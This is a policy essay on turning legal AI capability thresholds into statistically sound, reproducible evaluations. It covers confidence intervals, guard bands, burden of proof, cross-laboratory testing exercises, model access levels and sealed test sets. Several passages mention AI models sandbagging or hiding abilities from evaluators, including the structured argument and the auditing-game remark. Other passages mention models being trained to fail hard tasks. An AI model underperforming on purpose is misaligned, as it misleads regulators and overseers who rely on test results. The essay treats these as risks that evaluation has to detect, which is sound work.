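Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, complained that AI researchers had largely ignored how other sciences handle this problem. He treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary collection of similar tasks. If the model solves a share p̂ of n tasks, the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which is 4.6 percentage points here. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 3.0 to 21.0 per cent. If many laboratories repeated the test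 with fresh tasks, about 95 per cent of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate.

That formula works well only for large tests. For small ones, statisticians often prefer the Wilson interval. It contains every true rate p that would make the observed score unsurprising, meaning that p̂ is within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. For a score of 6 out of 50, the interval runs from about 5.6 to 23.8 per cent. This includes the 20 per cent threshold, so the laboratory hasn't shown that the model is below it.

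If the laboratory uses 200 tasks and the model solves 24, the score is still 12 per cent, but the interval shrinks to about 8.2 to 17.2 per cent. The laboratory can then say that the model is below the line, provided the tasks are independent of one another.

### When 200 results are worth fewer

Test writers often produce tasks in groups, such as several questions about one passage or several attacks on one network. A model that fails one task in a group will probably fail the others. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the groups made the standard error three times larger. On another reading test, it changed the standard error by only 10 per cent.

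Suppose the 200 hacking tasks are 40 puzzles in five versions each, and that this makes the standard error 1.7 times larger. The 200 tasks then provide about as much information as 69 independent ones. The interval widens to roughly 6 to 22 per cent, and the laboratory can no longer say that the model is below the threshold.

Treating repeated attempts as separate tasks is a similar mistake. A laboratory could give the model 50 tasks four times each, count 24 successes in 200 attempts and report the narrow interval. But if the model solved the same 6 tasks every time and never solved the other 44, the extra attempts add no information about how it would do on new tasks, and the correct interval is still 5.6 to 23.8 per cent.

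More attempts at each question help when the model's results vary between attempts. In an example of Miller's where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, four attempts at each question narrow the confidence interval by about 30 per cent, and unlimited attempts would narrow it by only about 42 per cent. He advises against switching off the model's randomness to get steadier scores, because this can change the score. In another of his examples, a model that averages 67 per cent scores 75 per cent with the randomness off, which would put it over a threshold of 70 per cent.

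The model that always solves the same 6 tasks also shows why a law should specify what it is measuring. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind. The model's benchmark accuracy is 12 per cent, with no uncertainty, but its generalized accuracy could be anywhere from about 6 to 24 per cent. A developer could correctly cite the first figure while a regulator correctly cites the second. Generalized accuracy is usually the relevant measure, because attackers aren't limited to the tasks in a benchmark.

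NIST also demonstrates a method that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each model. With data from 22 models, this method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did. But it relies on more assumptions, and a developer's lawyers could challenge each one.

None of these calculations allows for mistakes in grading. Suppose the grading program in the 200-task test accepts only the expected solution to each task and so rejects 30 per cent of correct solutions. The true success rate is then about 17 per cent, not 12, and the top of the interval rises from 17.2 to nearly 25 per cent. Adding tasks wouldn't help, because the grader would make the same mistake on them.

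The international guidance on elicitation, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), therefore tells evaluators to check automated grades against human ones on a representative sample. The AI judge used by Jin and colleagues made models look more dangerous by overrating the harmfulness of their answers, but it also made them look safer by scoring their resistance to harmful requests 23.8 points higher than experts did.

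Official guidance is still being developed. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is a draft of voluntary practices that was open for comment until 31 March 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. A second NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), opened for comment in late November. NAAIMES excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

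### No successes at all

If a model fails all 60 independent trials, Miller's formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model certainly can't do the task. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time would fail 60 times in a row about one time in twenty, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is about 5 per cent. (When every trial fails, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.) An attacker who made 60 attempts using a model with a 5 per cent success rate would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

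The evaluator needs about 300 failures in a row to bring the bound down to 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1 per cent. At AISI's average of $10 for a long hacking run, 3,000 runs would cost $30,000. A frontier developer can easily afford that, but a laboratory trial with 3,000 volunteers would not be feasible.

The 60 runs count as separate observations only if they are independent. If the scaffold lacks a tool that the task requires, all 60 fail for the same reason, and the evaluator has in effect observed only one failure.

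It is much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Once the evaluator has made sure that the model didn't find the answer key, a single success proves that it can do the task at least sometimes, but no number of failures proves that it can't. Poor elicitation makes it even harder to show that an ability is missing, because it nearly always lowers the score, so the true upper bound is higher than the one the evaluator calculates.

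The two claims also call for different tasks. To show that a model lacks an ability, an evaluator should use tasks that are easier than the real-world task, since a model that can't break into an undefended network won't break into a defended one. To show that a model has the ability, the evaluator should use tasks at least as hard as the real-world task. If a company tests only with easy tasks and its model passes, the company has learned fairly little.

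### Guard bands and the burden of proof

Inspectors who measure mercury in waste water face the same problem when a reading is close to the legal limit. In 2012 the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) published *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment*, which distinguishes between accepting an item that breaks the limit and rejecting an item that meets it. Moving the acceptance point makes one of these mistakes rarer and the other more common. The JCGM treats the choice of that point as a business or policy decision, so statisticians can't make it for a legislature.

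The guard band is the distance between the legal limit and the point of acceptance. Without one, the inspector just compares the reading with the limit. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories, calls this "shared risk", because an item that measures exactly at the limit has up to a 50 per cent chance of being over it. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the British accreditation body, argues that this comparison can't be a valid decision rule on its own.

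For an AI threshold, the direction of the guard band depends on which side has the burden of proof. If the developer must show that its model is below 20 per cent, the whole interval has to be below 20, which on a 50-task test means the model solves 4 tasks or fewer. The model must solve at least 16 for the whole interval to be above 20, as it has to be if the regulator must show that the model has reached the threshold. If the model solves between 5 and 15 tasks, whichever side has the burden of proof has not met it.

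| Result | 95% interval | Developer must show the model is below 20% | Score compared with 20%, no guard band | Regulator must show the model is above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 50 (12%) | 5.6–23.8% | Crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| 24 of 200 (12%) | 8.2–17.2% | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| 14 of 50 (28%) | 17.5–41.7% | Crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| 56 of 200 (28%) | 22.2–34.6% | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |

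The burden of proof determines the outcome for both of these scores with 50 tasks, but for neither with 200. A small test also makes the burden very hard to meet. If the developer has it, a model with a true rate of 15 per cent would pass a 50-task test only about one time in nine. If the regulator has it, the same test would show that a model with a true rate of 25 per cent had crossed the threshold only about one time in six.

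The burden of proof affects how well companies test. A developer that has to prove its model is below the threshold benefits from a larger, more precise test. With only 15 tasks, it couldn't prove this even if the model solved none of them. If the model is instead presumed to be below the threshold, the developer benefits from an imprecise test, so a regulator with the burden of proof should run the test itself or at least set its size.

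Other regulators have dealt with this by setting a separate requirement for precision. ILAC cites a rule that the uncertainty in tests of liquid meters must be less than a fifth of the permitted error. For an AI test, a rule might require a standard error of no more than 3 points at the threshold, which takes about 180 independent tasks. The World Anti-Doping Agency uses the same guard band for all laboratories, however precise they are, so an athlete's result doesn't depend on which laboratory did the test. It adds the margin above the limit, in the athlete's favour, as police do with speeding drivers.

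ILAC also describes rules with more than two outcomes, such as pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. The model that solved 6 of 50 tasks would get a conditional pass, because its score is below the limit but inside the guard band. A law could then require, for instance, that the developer keep extra safeguards in place until it has tested the model on another 150 tasks. This seems better than requiring a yes or no when the data can't support either.

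The JCGM's method applies only to a single quantity with an essentially unique true value, and it assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for known biases. A model's success rate at 2 million tokens is a different quantity from its success rate at 50 million, so the law or the plan has to name the conditions. Weak elicitation is a known bias that nobody can fully correct. Suppose the developer allows 6 percentage points for it and must then show that the measured rate is below 14 per cent. The result of 24 out of 200, or 12 per cent, would no longer pass. The developer would need nearly 1,200 tasks to pass with the same percentage.

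### False alarms and missed crossings

A false alarm wastes the developer's time and money. It also harms the public, because scientists lose access to a useful model or have to work around its filters, and people stop taking alarms seriously if they are frequent. A missed crossing usually does no harm, because most dangerous models will not be used in a catastrophe, but in rare cases it could lead to the deaths of a very large number of people.

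If every success rate seemed equally likely before the test, a result of 6 out of 50 leaves about a 9 per cent chance that the model is over the threshold. Treating it as over the threshold is then worthwhile if a missed crossing costs at least ten times as much as a false alarm. If the safeguards and delay cost $20 million, a missed crossing would have to cost about $200 million on average. That is equivalent to a 20 per cent chance of a disaster costing $1 billion, the amount of property damage in California's definition of catastrophic risk. A company could reasonably doubt that the chance is that high. If the safeguards and delay cost only $2 million, a 2 per cent chance would be enough. The required chance is also lower if the disaster would cost much more than $1 billion, as an engineered pandemic would.

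This is the main argument for treating a "cannot rule out" result as a crossed threshold, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Another argument is that the developer controls the quality of the test and should bear the consequences of a poor one. The EU's Code of Practice also leans toward this approach. Its recitals, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, invoke the precautionary principle where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment.

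Nobody can rule out an ability completely. Taken literally, a rule that a threshold is crossed unless the ability can be ruled out would therefore put every model over every threshold, including plainly harmless ones. The rule works only with a stated standard, such as "the 95 per cent upper bound, after an allowance of 6 points for better elicitation, is below 20 per cent". Without such a standard, a company that writes "we cannot rule it out" can decide case by case how much doubt is too much.

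A regulator could require extra security for a model that might have crossed the threshold, but still have to prove that it did before fining anyone. The same score of 6 out of 50 would then be enough to require the extra security but not to impose a fine.

### From several tests to one level

Most thresholds cover more than one test can measure, so someone has to combine the results of several. The simplest way is to use a single cut-off. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* sorts tasks by difficulty, plots the model's success rate at each level, and finds the difficulty at which the rate falls to a preset figure, such as 10 per cent. Irregular accepts that this loses detail, but argues that decision-makers often need one number.

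A model's measured level depends heavily on the success rate chosen as the cut-off. Suppose a model solves 95 per cent of easy tasks, 40 per cent of medium ones and 12 per cent of hard ones. Its level is "hard" with a cut-off of 10 per cent but only "easy" with a cut-off of 50 per cent. If the 12 per cent comes from solving 6 tasks out of 50, even the "hard" rating is doubtful, because the confidence interval includes rates below 10 per cent.

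A developer can game a single cut-off by stopping the test at a small token budget, or by training the model to fail a few of the hardest tasks. It could also reclassify some of the hard tasks that the model solves as medium. That would be difficult to challenge, because people are poor judges of which tasks are hard for AI models. On the GPQA-Diamond science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the question writers' difficulty ratings and the difficulty for the models.

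A weighted set of tests covers more capabilities than a single test and is harder to defeat by training against one test. But an average lets a weakness in one area cancel out a strength in another. Suppose three tests count equally, the threshold is 60, and a model scores 85 on planning an attack, 85 on writing the software and 5 on sending convincing emails. Its average of 58 is below the threshold, although a criminal could write the emails himself. A developer can exploit this by lowering whichever score is easiest to lower, or by arguing for weights that keep its model below the threshold.

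Jin and colleagues do not combine their three measures, because the measures are in different units and a sum would be meaningless. Irregular avoids the averaging problem in another way, by listing the combinations of abilities that would be enough to carry out an attack and counting a model as a risk if it has any one combination. In the example, planning and writing software would be one such combination.

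The third method is a structured argument, in which the developer sets out a conclusion, the claims that support it and the evidence for each claim, and experts try to find the weak points. An argument from inability might run like this:

1. Every realistic way of carrying out the attack requires the model to do a certain task.
2. The test tasks are no harder than that task.
3. The evaluators elicited the model at least as well as an attacker could.
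4. The model was not sandbagging.
5. The upper bound on its success rate is below the threshold.

Only the fifth claim is about statistics, and a company may be used to reporting only that one. If reviewers are 90 per cent confident in each claim and the claims are independent, they should be about 59 per cent confident that all five are true. If one of the claims is wrong, the conclusion could still be right, but the argument would no longer show that it is.

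The Code comes close to requiring such an argument. A developer must give the AI Office a detailed justification for accepting a model's risks, including its safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. But the Code also allows purely qualitative estimates of risk, such as "moderate", so two developers could support the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence.

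Structured arguments are the easiest of the three methods to game with words. A developer can leave out an awkward experiment, phrase a claim too loosely to be refuted, or choose reviewers who are likely to agree. Reviewers can resist this if someone other than the developer appoints them, they can see the raw results, and they must publish their strongest objection. Even so, a structured argument is probably the best way to support a claim that a model lacks an ability, because the other two methods leave the first four claims unstated. A single cut-off is better suited to triggering closer examination.

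### Why the rule has to come first

All three methods fail if the developer can choose the rule after seeing the results. Suppose a model's true rate is exactly 20 per cent. It has about a 2 per cent chance of solving 4 or fewer of 50 tasks and being declared below the threshold. If the developer runs ten such tests with fresh tasks and reports only the lowest score, the chance rises to about 17 per cent. The developer could also keep adding tasks until the interval falls below 20 per cent, drop a few tasks as faulty, or switch to another kind of interval, and each choice might look reasonable to someone who didn't know about the others.

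ILAC expects laboratories and their customers to agree on the decision rule before measuring, because the same reading can pass with one guard band and fail with another. For AI, AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) relays similar advice from the French government's evaluation institute to establish first which decision the work will inform and what results would change the next step.

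A registered plan for the hacking test would specify the model version, the tasks, the elicitation budget, the number of attempts and the grader. It would also state the type of interval, the guard band, who has the burden of proof, when the evaluator may exclude a task, and what happens if the result is inconclusive. The developer could file the plan with a regulator or an auditor, which would keep dangerous tasks secret while still recording when the plan was made.

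The Code does not quite require a developer to set its criteria before seeing test results. The developer must confirm its framework, including its criteria for acceptable risk, at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, but by then it may already have most of its test results. It can also update the framework later, as long as it records what it changed and why.

Registration shouldn't stop evaluators from running unplanned experiments. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study of how search and other settings change models' answers, corrected its main results for the number of comparisons and labelled the rest exploratory. A safety rule could treat unplanned results differently depending on what they show. The developer should act on a result that shows a model can do something dangerous, but if a result suggests that the model is safe after all, the developer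 should register a new test and run it on new tasks.

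## Would another laboratory get the same result?

A decision rule fixed in advance stops a laboratory from picking its most convenient result, but a second laboratory could apply the same rule to the same model and still reach a different finding. The laboratories may have tested different versions of the model, or given it different prompts, tools or token budgets. A task may have worked in only one laboratory. The graders may have disagreed, or the model may have seen some of the answers in training.

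The best evidence on how much this matters comes from three joint exercises run by members of the international network of government AI institutes, now called NAAIMES. On a simple test, laboratories that shared their code and logs ended up with closely matching results. Tests of agents add several sources of error.

### One model, three laboratories

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model with public weights, in late 2024. The conditions favored agreement, since all three institutes tested the same model on easy public benchmarks and their experts met every week. The institutes chose these benchmarks because they wanted to study the testing methods rather than the model.

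On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore got 89.9 per cent, the UK 94.8 and the US 96.4. All three had shown the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step. When they compared code and transcripts, they found they had extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on how much it could write. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2, and the spread of the three scores (their standard deviation) fell from about 3.4 points to 0.9.

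Prompts caused a larger gap on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The British institute gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore's institute added four examples and got 77.5. The American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time improving its instructions, and got 82.7. If a law had set a threshold of 80, only the American institute would have found that the model crossed it. The other two made no mistake, but their scores understated what the model could do.

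The British and American institutes also tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in 2024, but they mostly ran different tests. Dividing the work covers more risks, but it doesn't show whether the two institutes would have got the same results on the same tests.

### Agents, broken tasks and graders

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the network's second exercise, which looked at whether results change with the language of the test (*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). The third, in 2025, was on agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results in two parts, one on hacking and one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

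In the hacking part of the exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two public models on 40 professional-level puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. They started from the same set-up, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and then each institute changed different settings. The exercise therefore shows which settings matter, but not how much the institutes' results would have differed if they had worked alone.

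Most of the changes had little effect on the scores. Doubling the token limit added almost nothing, though this is a poor guide to current models, which often gain a lot from higher limits. Removing the tool for running Python made no significant difference either, because the models found other ways to run it. But on Intercode, one model used 13 times as many tokens without the tool, and the other used 120 times as many. A laboratory with a low token limit might have seen a much lower score.

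Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, made Model E perform significantly worse but hardly affected Model F. This is probably because Model F's set-up had two further settings that ruled out unlikely words. Two laboratories could therefore both report a temperature of 1.15 and still have tested under different conditions.

The list of key findings in the same document swaps the two models, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter summary, repeats the swap. The detailed statistics and charts support the first version, so the swapped version is probably wrong, but someone who had only the shorter summary couldn't have noticed.

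Broken tasks are a more serious problem. Seah and colleagues searched the failed Intercode runs for signs of a fault in the test environment, such as a missing file or an unavailable service. They found them in 40 per cent of Model F's failures and 13 per cent of Model E's. The instructions for one task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this error caused 4 out of 10 attempts to fail.

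Suppose a model fails 44 of 100 runs, and 40 per cent of those failures involve a fault. Fixing the faults could raise its score from 56 to as much as 74. The gain would probably be smaller, because the model might have failed some of those runs anyway, and the tasks could still be solved in other ways. But a laboratory that repaired its environment or excluded the faulty tasks could honestly report a much higher score than one that did neither.

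Even without faults, the results varied a lot between attempts. For 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F solved the task in some attempts and failed it in others. Two laboratories that each ran the benchmark once would often get different results on a particular task, even if their overall scores were similar.

The fraud and leaks part used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Singapore ran the tests, and two AI models and staff from the participating institutes graded the transcripts. One AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. In a typical dispute, an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. The human graders failed it for going along with part of the request, but some AI graders passed it because it hadn't finished.

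A disagreement on 23 per cent of tasks can change the score by less than 23 points, because wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel out. If a grader wrongly passes 18 runs out of 100 and wrongly fails 5, the score rises by 13 points. In most languages the AI graders were more lenient than the humans, so their errors didn't fully cancel out.

Human graders are not a perfect standard either. Some were more willing than others to mark a difficult case as impossible to assess. The Canadian contributors give Model A's overall pass rate in English as 57.1 per cent and the French contributors give it as 60 per cent, apparently for the same runs.

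Two members of the network, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), followed this up by testing whether agents leak data during ordinary work, partly because human and automated graders had disagreed in the earlier exercise. They also tried to make the tasks and tools more realistic, according to Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*. The network as a whole doesn't appear to have run a fourth exercise by early December. After the network's July meeting in Seoul, AISI wrote that the members would next work on further guidance, particularly for agents.

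### Was it the same model?

In all these exercises the laboratories knew which model they were testing, but an outsider checking a company's figure is often less sure. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath. Epoch AI, the research group behind the benchmark, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10 per cent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more computing power or a different set of problems. The public version was also a different model from the one OpenAI had tested in December.

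Both figures could be right. OpenAI's was better evidence of what the company could get out of its own technology, and Epoch's of what customers were getting. But if a law had set a threshold at 20 per cent, a regulator would have needed to know which of the two models it covered.

The same weights can also perform differently on different servers. NAAIMES warns that companies hosting a model may limit how much text it can read at once, or store its weights as less precise numbers to save memory. Software bugs can also make the model perform worse. Even at a temperature of zero, where a model should always choose its most likely next word, the answers can vary because of how the server groups requests.

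NAAIMES advises evaluators to run a few tasks first and investigate if the results are far from the published ones. This will catch a badly damaged model. But an evaluator who keeps adjusting the set-up until the scores match may just be copying the developer's mistakes.

### How much disagreement is normal?

Researchers in other fields expect results to differ between laboratories, and they measure by how much. The usual method comes from ISO 5725, an international standard on measurement accuracy. An organiser sends identical samples to several laboratories, and each one measures its sample several times under constant conditions. For AI, the sample would be a fixed version of a model, and every laboratory would follow the same written procedure.

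Suppose eight laboratories each run a hacking test four times. Within a typical laboratory, the scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, which measures repeatability. The eight laboratories' averages have a standard deviation of about 6.2. Part of this is chance variation that remains after averaging four runs. Its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 3²/4, or 2.25. Subtracting 2.25 from 6.2² leaves about 36, so the standard deviation between laboratories is about 6.

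A single score from one laboratory contains both kinds of error. The measure of reproducibility is their combined standard deviation, √(3² + 6²), or about 6.7 points.

The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 6.7, or about 9.5 points, so 95 per cent of differences between laboratories will be smaller than 1.96 times that, or about 19 points. Two runs in the same laboratory should usually differ by no more than about 8 points. If a company scored a model at 57 and a government laboratory scored it at 41, the 16-point gap wouldn't show that either had made a mistake.

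If each laboratory reported the average of four runs, the limit would fall only from 19 points to 17, because most of the disagreement comes from differences in method. If the laboratories instead agreed on a scaffold and a grader, and this halved the standard deviation between them to 3 points, the limit would fall to about 12 even with single runs.

These figures also affect the guard band. Suppose the threshold is 60, and the developer must show with 95 per cent confidence that its model is below it. If the developer considers only the variation between its own runs, it needs a margin of 1.645 × 3, or about 5 points, and a score of 52 passes. If the margin must also cover differences between laboratories, it is about 11 points, and 52 fails. The larger margin is right if the finding is supposed to hold wherever the test takes place. A study like this could also supply the limit on disagreement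 that the EU's Code of Practice leaves out.

When the method is applied to AI capabilities and all eight laboratories use the same tasks, it leaves out the uncertainty about how results would differ on other tasks. The evaluator has to add that uncertainty separately.

The highest result may also be a better estimate than the average. If eight laboratories measure the mercury in a water sample and one result is far above the rest, that result is probably a mistake. But if seven laboratories get 40 from a model and the eighth gets 60 with a better scaffold, the model can probably score 60. ISO 5725 includes tests for spotting outliers, but an AI evaluator should read the transcripts before discarding a high result. The result should count unless the model cheated, the grader was wrong, or the laboratory used more resources than the threshold allows.

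The network's 2024 exercise resembled this kind of study, but it involved only three laboratories, which is too few for a reliable estimate. Nobody appears to have published a full study of this kind for a test of dangerous capabilities.

### What to keep for a rerun

The three institutes could explain their GSM8K scores only because they had kept their code and transcripts. NAAIMES recommends keeping most of the items below.

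| What to keep | What a second laboratory can check with it |
|---|---|
| Model identifier, host and fingerprint | Whether it is testing the same model |
| Exact version of the code, scaffold and tools | Whether the software explains a difference |
| Tasks and test environments, as used | Whether a file, service or instruction was faulty |
| Prompts, sampling settings, reasoning effort, token limit, number of attempts, and which safeguards were on | Whether the model had the same chance to succeed |
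| Full transcripts of every run | Whether the model refused, cheated or ran into a fault |
| Grading instructions and the graders' own records | Whether the disagreement lies in the grading |
| Failed, excluded and discarded runs, with the reasons | Whether the first laboratory reported only its best result |

Laboratories are most likely to lose the last item, because they produce many trial runs and delete them. NAAIMES suggests labelling each run as debugging, development or final. Without the labels, a second laboratory couldn't tell whether a run was left out because it was only practice or because its result was inconvenient.

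The fingerprint can be a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file. Changing a single number in a model's weights produces a completely different string. A model's name is much weaker evidence, because a company can change the model without changing its name. The record should also include hashes of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and any filters, since these can change the answers while the weights stay the same.

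A model's hash is useful only if the model still exists. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that independent replication requires stable access to a model even after the developer has replaced it. A developer could make this possible by keeping an unchanged copy of each model for as long as anyone might dispute its evaluation.

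### Proving which model took the test

An evaluator who reaches a model over the internet can't calculate the hash of its weights and has to trust the developer's figure. Attested computing could remove much of the need for trust. It relies on a chip that contains a secret key from its manufacturer, and works roughly like this:

1. When the test machine starts, the chip records a hash of the software it loads.
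2. That software calculates hashes of the model's weights, the settings and the test code.
3. The model takes the test, and the software adds a hash of the transcripts.
4. The chip signs the whole list with its secret key.
5. The evaluator checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records, and the software hash against a version that experts have inspected.

If everything matches, the developer can't later claim that the evaluator tested a different model, and can't have swapped in a weaker one. But this proves only which model was tested. The company's ordinary servers would also have to produce signed hashes to show that customers are using the same model. The signature also doesn't show whether the tasks were good, and it can't be trusted if someone has broken the chip's security.

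The same technology could allow testing in a sealed environment, where the developer can't see the test questions and the evaluator can't see the model's weights. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside testing has to protect the evaluator's information as well as the developer's, and that current methods do this badly. A developer that sees the questions could train its next model on them.

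Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools probably need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale. Secure enclaves, the sealed environments, still require all parties to be online at the same time.

### How much access does the second laboratory need?

The EU's Code requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels that they think correspond to these standards. The table combines their levels with examples of what each kind of access can include.

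| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers, possibly including the model's reasoning; use a helpful-only model or switch off filters | System prompt, available tools, a list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also train the model on their own data, and see the probabilities it gives to possible words and some of its internal states | Also test methods, sample sizes, confidence intervals and sampling settings | Large improvements in capability |
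| AL3 | Also examine and change all its internal states, and control how further training works | Also full internal test reports, testers' transcripts and the design of the company's scaffold | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

The difference between AL1 and AL2 matters a lot for sandbagging. In the auditing game by Taylor and colleagues, recovering the hidden abilities took further training, which an evaluator with AL1 access couldn't try.

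The levels are less suited to replication. To repeat a company's test of an agent, a second laboratory mainly needs the company's scaffold, transcripts and grading rules, and may not need to see inside the model. But the proposal includes the scaffold's design and the full test reports only in the most comprehensive disclosures, which it pairs with the deepest access to the model. To check reproducibility, a regulator could ask for AL3 information with AL1 access to the model. This would also be safer for the company, because word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and deeper access makes the model easier to copy.

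Time matters as much as access. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, far less than the Code's 20 business days. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but usually can't build a new scaffold or rerun failed tests. A longer period also has a drawback, because the developer may change the model before release, and the evaluators will then have tested a version that nobody uses.

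Evaluators who work inside the companies could have more time and see more. The heads of several AI companies called for this arrangement in September 2026. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations replied with conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want each company to host several independent organisations and let them publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from the company staff's. At present, a company can usually publish one figure without showing how far evaluators disagree. If companies accepted these conditions, the public would regularly learn how far competent evaluators disagree about the same model.

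### Tests that nobody can publish

The simplest way to make a test reproducible is to publish everything online. For weapons and hacking tests this could be dangerous, because the questions and answers may amount to instructions. It could also ruin the test, because developers gather training data from the web and a model may be trained on the answers. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's member of the network, recommends openness by default, with exceptions for both risks.

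Suppose a model can answer 40 per cent of a set of questions without memorisation, but has also memorised the answers to a random tenth of them. It will score about 46 per cent. A second laboratory using new questions will get about 40 per cent, and the gap will look like a difference in method. Outsiders can seldom check for this. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index found that no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

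Some test writers put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every file so that developers can find the files and remove them from their training data. This works only if developers cooperate and nobody copies the questions without the string.

Sealed test sets are safer. The test's author splits the tasks at random, publishes some and keeps the rest secret. If a model scores 70 on the public tasks and 55 on the sealed ones, and both sets are large, it was probably trained on some of the public answers or very similar ones. ISED Canada warns that the sealed part has to be large, because developers can use published tasks to generate thousands of similar ones for training.

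But secrecy makes errors harder to find. Anyone could have found the wrong file name in the Intercode task because the benchmark is public. In a sealed test, an error like that might go unnoticed for years and lower every model's score.

A trusted repository is probably the best compromise. An independent body would store the sealed tasks, let vetted experts check them for errors, and run the tests for anyone with a good reason to ask. ISED Canada considers impartial third parties, including the network's institutes, well suited to holding such data. It suggests different levels of detail for different audiences. The public could learn how the tasks were made and checked and see a few harmless examples, while governments and other vetted bodies could see more sensitive material. The developer could receive the detailed findings it needs to fix its model.

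Governments don't share everything with one another either. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that the two institutes share some kinds of information with the rest of the network, withhold others, and decide the remainder case by case. A regulator in a third country might therefore have to accept a British result it couldn't reproduce, or build its own test and risk getting a different result.

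### A reproducibility rule for NeurIPS

Scientific publishers could also put pressure on companies. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. The rule would apply to papers claiming that a powerful model is safe enough, below a threshold or adequately protected. It would apply to benchmark scores only if the authors used them to support such a conclusion.

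They complain that the most important claims often have the least checkable evidence. An ordinary image-recognition paper usually comes with code and a fixed test set, but a company that reports that its model gives no significant help with biological weapons almost never publishes the test procedure or its reasons for choosing the threshold.

Under the proposal, authors would list every safety claim in the paper. For each, they would state which version of the model they tested, under what conditions and with what uncertainty. They would then have three options:

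- **Public:** By default, they publish the prompts, code, grading rules and model identifiers, so that anyone can rerun the test.
- **Controlled:** If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material, and the authors publish a summary.
- **Restricted:** If even a confidential panel can't see the material, the authors may mention the result as background, but may not use it to claim that a model is below a threshold or ready for release.

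The conference would start with a checklist in the first year. In the second, it would try out a panel of five to seven academics and government institute staff on at most five papers. In the third, it would add labels to accepted papers and introduce penalties ranging from a request for revision to rejection.

The restricted option is the most valuable part, because a company could no longer present a secret test as scientific proof of safety. The controlled option is weaker than it seems, because the panel would judge whether the evidence was adequate rather than rerun the test to see whether it got the same score.

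Vishwarupe and colleagues answer five objections. The first, that some safety information is too dangerous to release, is weak because the proposed rule allows confidential review. A related objection is that the review panel might leak secrets or be too close to the companies. The proposal would exclude reviewers who had worked with the authors in the past five years and would log all access to the material. This is sensible, but the panel could be hard to fill because many of the few people qualified to review such tests have worked with the companies.

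Another objection is that an offline test may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in real use, however often others repeat it. "Turning Legal Capability Thresholds for AI into Reproducible Evaluations" accepts this and would require researchers to state openly how the test differs from real use, which is a fair answer.

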